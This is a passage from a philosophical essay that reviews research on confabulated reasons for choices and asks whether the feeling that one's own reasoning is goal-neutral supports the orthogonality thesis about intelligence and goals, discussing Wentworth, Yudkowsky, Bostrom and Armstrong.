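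In response, Cushman separates rationalisation that improves reasoning from rationalisation that protects the person's interests or self-image. A study cited by the philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn gives an example of the second kind. People who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to say that cows have emotions than people who had just eaten cashews. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. Unless researchers can say in advance which kind they are looking at, they can count every helpful case as support and set every harmful one aside. Cushman leaves it to future experiments to test whether the helpful kind happens, how often, and how strongly it affects people.

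Even if the benefits turn out to be small, invented reasons can become accurate if people adopt them, as the philosopher Adina Roskies points out. A belief or desire that a person adopts to explain one act can cause her next one. If the man with the brunette's photograph comes to believe that he likes dark hair, and picks dark-haired women in later rounds for that reason, then "because of her dark hair" will be true of those later choices.

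### Reasons offered as justifications

Carruthers and Cushman both assume that people who explain a choice are trying to say what caused it. But people may often be justifying the choice instead, like Swati in Bortolotti's stocking example. On this view, psychologists have often treated a defence of a choice as a failed attempt to say what caused it. Bortolotti does not think this applies to every case, because some people, like Roberto, whom she also discusses, are wrong about the cause.

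The social uses of giving reasons support this. Levy suggests that people put their behaviour into words largely so that others can predict it, copy it or criticise it, and Pärnamets, Johansson and Hall suggest something similar. For these purposes, a listener often needs to know what a person will stand by in future more than what went on in her head when she chose. Someone who praises the jam in her hand has told the interviewer something useful even if the qualities she praises played no part in her choice.

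If people are mostly justifying their choices, their reasons should describe merits of the option, and people should drop or qualify those reasons when someone asks plainly what caused the choice. Nearly all the reasons given for stockings, faces and jam do describe merits. The first prediction also fits the patient who defended his smiling face by asking who wants a sad one, and the people who knowingly explained the wrong photograph.

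The second part fits the evidence less well. The experimenters in the word-pair study asked directly whether the memorised words had influenced the answers, and the students' replies bore little relation to the real effects. That question is about a cause and is hard to mistake for a request to defend a choice of detergent. The patient who stood up is also a poor fit, because he gave thirst as the cause of his standing, not as a merit of it, and he was wrong about the cause.

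The shoppers who denied an effect of position may have meant only that they had not counted position in favour of a pair, and they would have been right about that. This explanation does not fit the students, who often claimed influences that had not occurred. Stafford's distinction between failing to report a cause and being unable to report it does not account for these claims either, because it applies only to causes that people left out.

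The attitude studies are also evidence against the justification account, because attitudes shifted even when people only confirmed a false answer without justifying it.

A simple experiment would help show whether these false reasons are justifications. After a swap, researchers could ask some people what is good about the option, others what made them pick it, and others whether they remember thinking of a particular feature of it before they chose. If the false reasons mostly disappeared when the questions were more exact, most of them were probably justifications. If people claimed to remember a thought they could not have had, the justification account would be wrong about them.

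Different accounts can explain different cases. Justification best explains the people who noticed a swap and kept quiet, while Carruthers's account best explains P.S. and the people who took a doctored form as their own opinion. Of the three, only Cushman's offers an explanation of why people would then change their minds, and it has the least direct evidence.

### Why confidence and fluency don't help

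A sign such as confidence can help distinguish true reasons from false ones only if it is more common with one than with the other. Suppose half of the reasons people give are true, and people sound confident when giving 80% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones. Then half of the confident reasons are true, the same share as among all reasons, so confidence doesn't help a listener judge whether a reason is true.

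The real figures are unknown, but all three accounts suggest they will be close. A reason that people infer from a plausible theory will sound plausible whether or not the theory fits the case. People can also state a wrong reason fluently, because the idea behind it is familiar. Sincerity is no better as a sign of accuracy, since everyone who confabulates is sincere. The limited evidence supports this. Raters could not distinguish reasons given after a swap of faces from ordinary ones, and in Morris and colleagues' studies, people who considered themselves insightful were not reliably more accurate.

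Morris and colleagues cite research in which people's confidence in a choice often tracked how good the choice was. In one of the political studies, people were also more likely to correct a false answer when they had been confident of their original one. In both cases the confidence was about a choice or an opinion rather than the reasons for it, and someone can be right to feel sure that she wants the sunny flat but wrong about why she wants it.

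### When a reason is likely to be true

The circumstances of a choice are a better guide to whether an explanation of it is accurate than the manner of the person giving it. People tend to be accurate when the real cause was something they attended to and would expect to matter, as in the home and film studies. They tend to invent reasons when the real cause was hidden, seemed irrelevant or never occurred to them, and a more plausible explanation was available.

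The structure of the task probably matters too. Besides setting out every attribute in a table, Morris and colleagues gave people a long run of low-stakes choices. They acknowledge that this may have pushed people towards simple rules, which are easy to remember and report. But people may also pay less attention to choices that don't matter and begin to choose out of habit, which would make their reports less accurate. The researchers did not vary these features one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed. They expect people to find choices about other people harder to report, because a person may not want to know that a social bias affected her, or may know and not want to say so. Psychologists have no agreed theory of when people are aware of how they choose.

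It also helps if the person has something to check her explanation against. Someone who remembers the original pension fund, or holds a firm view on the question, can notice that a false answer doesn't fit. How the question is asked can also affect whether people invent a reason. An interviewer who says there may be no particular reason makes it easier to admit to having none. Asking during the choice, or right after it, gives people less time to forget.

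Specific detail helps too, as Ericsson and Simon argued, but only if outside evidence can confirm or contradict it, because people can also invent detail.

The best check is whether the reason fits the person's other choices. If light decides which flats the woman prefers, she should turn down dark ones, and give up some space or pay more rent for a sunny one. A friend who had watched her look at twenty flats could judge fairly well whether she was right. But because of Roskies's point, the choices used to test a reason have to come before anyone asks for it. Once the woman has told everyone she chose her flat for the light, she may start to look for light in the next one, and her later choices will then agree with a reason that was false when she first gave it. The home and film studies avoided this problem because people learned only after the hundredth choice that they would have to explain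 themselves.

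## Whether reasoning that feels goal-neutral is evidence that it is

A friend who watches the woman look at twenty flats can check whether she really cares about light. It is much harder to check whether her reasoning would work just as well for a goal she has never had. She may still feel sure that it would. If someone asked her to find the darkest flat in the city, she would notice herself starting to think of basements and narrow streets. A feeling like this can support a conclusion about intelligence in general:

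1. Whatever goal I consider, my reasoning seems to take it and look for means to achieve it.
2. My reasoning works the way it seems to.
3. Human intelligence is a fair model of general intelligence.
4. So general intelligence is goal-neutral.

These steps are a reconstruction, because people who believe in goal-neutral intelligence rarely argue explicitly from how their own reasoning feels. The best-known proponents rely mostly on other evidence.

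### Who argues this way

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, opens *What's General-Purpose Search* with a list of things a man called Benito did in his job over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, settling neighbours' complaints at a party, and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. Wentworth concludes that "you can give humans pretty arbitrary goals" and they will work out what to do. Having used the results himself, Wentworth thinks Benito did the work well. He argues from Benito's behaviour and doesn't cite anything Benito said about his own thinking.

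Wentworth also lists the steps someone might go through in planning a trip to the grocery store. The shopper's calendar is full, so she looks for a free slot first. She then picks a shop near wherever she will be, and goes late in the day so that she can take the frozen food straight home. Wentworth says that such reasoning happens "mostly at the subconscious level", so his steps are better read as a hypothesis about how people plan than as a report of what he noticed himself thinking.

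Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) that general intelligence is "retargetable towards arbitrary objectives". He offers humans as proof that such intelligence exists, mainly because they can learn to reason about subjects as different as geopolitics and quantum mechanics, an ability anyone can observe. He also admits that people don't use their general intelligence when they aren't concentrating, and that instincts often override their conscious decisions.

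A thought experiment in *Orthogonality Thesis*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, comes closer to relying on introspection. Yudkowsky imagines an alien who pays a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip people make, and says we would meet "no special intellectual difficulty" in working out how to make a lot of them. A reader will probably test this claim by imagining making the plans and noticing that nothing stops her. But the claim is also a prediction about what people would do, and manufacturers already work out how to make paperclips in bulk for much less money than the alien offers.

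The most openly introspective example is *An N=1 observational study on interpretability of Natural General Intelligence (NGI)*, whose author recorded himself solving a visual puzzle from September 2025. He treated his own mind as a sample of general intelligence, aiming to study the "general intelligence at hand in my own head". Recording his thoughts as he worked was sensible, for the reasons Ericsson and Simon gave. But he was pursuing only one goal, so the recording is little evidence of how he would reason about other goals.

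Introspection can also suggest ideas that researchers then test in other ways. According to *Introspection in AI*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon based an early AI program, the General Problem Solver, on intuitions about how people solve problems. They could then run the program to see which problems it solved, whether or not their intuitions about people were right.

### A tidy account of a different process

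Confabulation is most relevant to the assumption that reasoning works the way it seems to. People can be wrong about which goal they were pursuing. For example, the split-brain patient who stood up on command said he did so to get a drink.

*The limits of introspection*, a LessWrong post by Yvain, describes a possible example of confabulation in people with intact brains. In 1965, Zimbardo and colleagues had a researcher ask people to eat a bug. He was friendly to some and surly to others. Everyone ate it, but only the people he had been surly to said they had liked it. The experimenters proposed that the others knew they had eaten the bug to please him, while the people he was surly to needed another reason and settled on having liked it.

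Errors like this could make a person's reasoning look more goal-neutral than it is. Suppose the woman remembers choosing her flat for the light and her job for its usefulness, and concludes that the same reasoning served two quite different goals. If she actually wanted her friends' approval both times, her reasoning served the same goal in both choices. None of the experiments tested for this, but they give her a reason to be careful about counting her goals from memory.

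A means-end account can also be wrong about the kind of process that took place. If Cushman is right about rationalisation, people would describe their behaviour as a way of reaching a goal whether or not they had reasoned towards one. *Social agency*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly suggests that people who plan ahead are applying patterns they have learned socially, and asks why "agentic stories" about their behaviour are nevertheless so easy to tell. For example, a couple planning a wedding may book a band because every wedding they have been to had one. Afterwards they can truthfully say that a band gets people dancing, though they never looked for a way to do that.

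Even if people do have a general-purpose search, other processes may steer it. In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis describes three ways this could happen. Pain can set the problem, so that a person thinks only about how to stop the pain. Fear can interfere with the search by making her avoid certain plans. A reflex can override whatever she decides. Ruthenis thinks people seem to show all three.

Interference with the search for options would be the hardest to notice. Suppose a man who dreads telephone calls wants to find a tenant for his spare room. He thinks of posters, e-mails and friends of friends, compares them carefully, and picks the best, but never thinks of phoning anyone. His comparison may be faultless, and he will feel as if he looked for the best way to find a tenant. Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts that people will overlook things that didn't happen, such as an idea that never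 occurred to them.

### Plans that other people can check

Most of the experiments on invented reasons involved brief choices that people explained afterwards, and planning can be very different. Someone who has to ship books abroad by Christmas works on it for days or weeks, making lists, asking for quotes and telling her colleagues what she is doing. If she later misremembers her plan, she can check her old e-mails, and anyone can judge whether each step brought the books closer to arriving on time. She is also unlikely to be wrong about the goal, because somebody else gave it to her.

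How people behave when the facts change is also evidence of their goals. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants chocolate and puts his car keys in his pocket to drive to the supermarket. When he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, he takes the keys out and orders a chocolate pizza. If he had been driving to the supermarket out of habit, he would probably have gone anyway. His change of plan is good evidence that he wanted chocolate, and that evidence doesn't depend on his explanation.

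Yudkowsky says that people are "experts at planning, not experts on planning". He thinks they rarely lose track of their own plans but often get confused when they discuss goals in the abstract. He also thinks they don't know their own values. A person could therefore plan very well and still describe inaccurately how she does it.

This reply is strong, because nothing in the stocking or choice-blindness studies shows that people are wrong about the steps of a plan they are consciously following. But the steps a person is aware of don't show where her ideas came from. In Maier's experiment, people knew that they had tied a weight to the cord and swung it, but most could not say what had given them the idea. A commenter on another of Wentworth's essays, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), makes a similar point about AI systems. Even if a system compares a million plans and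 chooses the best, he says, "most of the action is in which plans were generated". If people think of better plans for some goals than for others, they could follow every conscious step of their reasoning without noticing this.

People also know a good deal about what they want. In Morris and colleagues' studies, choosers had an advantage over observers. This counts against Carruthers's view and against *The limits of introspection*, which concludes that our apparent insight into our own goals is "a product of the same machinery that infers goals and preferences in others".

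But a person can know how much weight she gives each feature without knowing whether she could choose equally well with different weights. Suppose the woman knows that she cares most about size and dislikes traffic, and a client asks her to find a tiny flat on the busiest road in town. She might do this perfectly, or she might keep favouring flats she would like herself and fail to spot what makes one cramped flat better than another. We can't tell which from her accurate report of her own tastes, because it describes the goal she already has.

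### Defending an answer and reaching a goal

The choice-blindness studies might seem to support goal-neutrality. A participant who had just marked that surveillance should be forbidden could argue moments later that it should be permitted. She appears to have a kind of reasoning that finds support for any conclusion it is given, much as general-purpose search finds a plan for any goal.

This is partly right, since arguing for an unexpected conclusion takes flexibility. But arguing for a conclusion is a different and often easier task than achieving a goal. A person defending an answer succeeds once her reasons sound good enough, and she can choose which facts to mention. A plan to have books delivered by Christmas fails if they arrive in January, however good the plan sounded.

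The participants' goal may not have changed much either. Whichever answer was on the form, they were trying to show that it was reasonable. Their success is evidence that they were good at defending many different conclusions, but only weak evidence that they could pursue very different goals.

This skill might help explain why reasoning feels goal-neutral. When a person wonders whether she could plan for some strange goal, she usually imagines a few opening steps, finds them plausible and decides that she could. She doesn't carry them out, so she doesn't run into any problems. In effect, she has argued that she could do it, and people can argue plausibly for many things that aren't true. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but it is a reason to give more weight to goals people have achieved than to goals they have only imagined pursuing.

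### How much the feeling can prove

Like confidence in a reason, the feeling of goal-neutrality is evidence only if it is less common when it is wrong. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the woman starts out thinking it equally likely that her reasoning is goal-neutral and that it isn't. Suppose also that she would have a 90% chance of feeling goal-neutral if she were, and an 80% chance if she weren't. Given that she has the feeling, the probability that her reasoning is goal-neutral is

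(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 ÷ 0.85, or about 53%.

The feeling has barely moved her. If reasoning that isn't goal-neutral had only a 20% chance of feeling as if it were, the result would be

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 82%.

The strength of this evidence therefore depends mostly on how often reasoning that isn't goal-neutral feels goal-neutral anyway. This probably happens often, because people don't notice the ideas they never have, they tend to describe what they do as a means to some end, and they don't see a plan fail when they only imagine carrying it out.

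However, people sometimes feel that their reasoning is biased toward a goal. In *Why Motivated Reasoning?* (2026), Wentworth describes playing the game *Civilization* at ten in the evening. He knows he should go to bed, but finds himself thinking that this turn isn't a natural place to stop. In cases like this, he says, "it feels like our brains have two internal plan-evaluators", one short-sighted and the other concerned with the long term. He suggests that the short-sighted one produces excuses that satisfy the other.

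If people usually noticed this kind of interference, not noticing any would be good evidence that there was none. But Wentworth's impression of two evaluators, like the impression of neutrality, is a claim about a mental process and could be mistaken in the same way. Someone who catches herself making excuses one evening doesn't know how many other evenings she made them without noticing. The true figure is probably closer to 80% than to 20%, but this is a judgement, and nobody has measured it.

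This weakens the argument but does not refute its conclusion. If the feeling were equally common whether or not reasoning was goal-neutral, the probability that the woman's reasoning was goal-neutral would stay at 50%, where she started. It would fall below 50% only if the feeling were *more* common when reasoning isn't goal-neutral, and the research on confabulation gives no reason to think so.

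She may also have other evidence. Suppose she has watched people achieve all sorts of goals, and thinks this would be three times as likely if human reasoning were goal-neutral as it would be if it weren't. That alone would take her from 50% to 75%. Adding the feeling would take her to 93% if she trusted it (the 20% case) and to 77% if she didn't (the 80% case). So if she came to distrust the feeling, she should drop from 93% to 77%, and still think goal-neutrality was likely.

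Even 77% may be slightly too high, because the calculation treats the feeling and the achievements as independent evidence. She may feel goal-neutral partly because she remembers succeeding at many different things, in which case the calculation counts some of her successes twice.

### What people can do with an assigned goal

The best evidence that reasoning is goal-neutral, apart from introspection, is that people succeed at unfamiliar tasks. Wentworth points out that Benito did most of the things on his list only once and still did a decent job. Someone who relied entirely on habits suited to particular goals should have done much worse.

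But flexible behaviour doesn't always come from flexible planning. *Searching for Goals* describes a small AI agent trained in a toy world. The researchers found goal-dependent reflexes that they could at least partly redirect towards other goals, but no long-range reasoning that they could redirect. Benito's work is much more varied than anything in a toy world, so reflexes are a poor explanation of it. Still, his tasks had a lot in common, such as booking things, persuading people and meeting deadlines. Wentworth himself says in the comments on his essay that most people mostly "operate out of cache", meaning they reuse solutions they already have.

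Assigned tasks also don't change a person's deeper motives. Benito shipped the books because it was his job, and presumably still wanted whatever he had wanted before. The people in Yudkowsky's thought experiment make paperclips to get rich. Such cases show that people can pursue many intermediate goals to serve ordinary human ones, but they don't directly show how someone would reason if she wanted paperclips for their own sake.

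That gap matters only if the reason for wanting something affects how well a person plans for it, and often the reason seems to make little difference. A professional wedding planner and a bride can draw up similar plans, though one wants a fee and the other wants to get married. In the comments on Wentworth's essay, a critic doubted that anyone could easily redirect an adult's planning to a new goal, even with a full understanding of her brain and the ability to edit it. Wentworth thought it basically could be done, but that the result would pursue its goal single-mindedly and be "quite different from normal humans".

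Another commenter doubted that a reasoner could serve all goals equally well. He said people find it much harder to work toward building enormous iron cubes than to seek status, though in theory they could aim at either. He compared this to the chess program Stockfish, which combines a search through possible moves with shortcuts for judging which moves are likely to win. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, the search would still work, but the shortcuts would not help, and its stored table of endgames would be useless.

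Wentworth answers that many shortcuts depend on a person's surroundings and not on her goal. Someone with a full calendar should look for a free slot first, whether she is planning a meeting, a holiday or a workout. A planner can also create new shortcuts by ignoring some of the difficulties. In a maze, she can pretend the walls aren't there and calculate the straight-line distance to the exit. The real route will be longer, but the straight line gives her a rough idea of which paths to try first, and she can do the same for any other destination.

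Human reasoning probably uses both kinds of shortcut. *Orthogonality is expensive* argues that a fully general system would need too many resources, so different designs will trade some generality for efficiency. If the same is true of brains, people could pursue an enormous range of goals but be far better at some than at others. The evidence from behaviour fits this well, but it is weaker evidence that people reason in the same way whatever the goal.

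### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) claims that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. This claim, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, is about possible minds and doesn't depend on how human reasoning works. He allows some exceptions. For example, a very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

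Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and his argument depends heavily on this definition. It doesn't include wisdom, so the objection that a truly wise being would see no point in counting grains of sand for ever doesn't apply. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at arranging for all his pain to happen on Tuesdays.

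Another objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths that would change what it wanted. Bostrom answers that the mind might have another desire strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever grasping them. These arguments do not rely on introspection, and he does not treat human beings as typical, since he describes them as a "small and fairly tight cluster" among all possible minds.

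Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal, except goals that are too complicated to handle or that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues that denying this has very strange consequences. For instance, there would have to be some goal that a human society could not achieve even with huge resources and every incentive to try, which he says seems to run "counter to everything we know about human nature".

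Unlike Bostrom, Armstrong relies on evidence from humans. He points to the range of human motives, from those of saints to those of serial killers, and calls human minds our only real model of general intelligence. He wrote that before large language models could do a wide range of assigned tasks, so there is now more than one kind of mind to study. Confabulation doesn't undermine most of his evidence, because he relies on what people have wanted and done.

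If a highly intelligent goal-neutral reasoner is possible, then giving it different goals would produce many of the combinations of intelligence and goal that Bostrom describes. But the orthogonality thesis could be true even if no such reasoner ever existed. Each goal might need its own kind of mind, with its own shortcuts, as a program that collects pawns needs different shortcuts from one that wins at chess. Almost every combination would then be possible, even though no single way of reasoning would serve every goal. So someone can stop trusting the feeling that her own reasoning is goal-neutral without giving up the orthogonality thesis.

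The orthogonality thesis also leaves open which minds are likely to exist. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for concluding that an unfriendly AI is likely because one is possible. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues that when minds have to compete, those whose goals favour becoming more intelligent and keeping their options open will tend to win. If so, intelligence and goals would be linked in the minds that survive, even if they could vary independently in principle. To find out, researchers would have to study how minds arise and compete, and a person cannot learn much about that from how her own reasoning feels.
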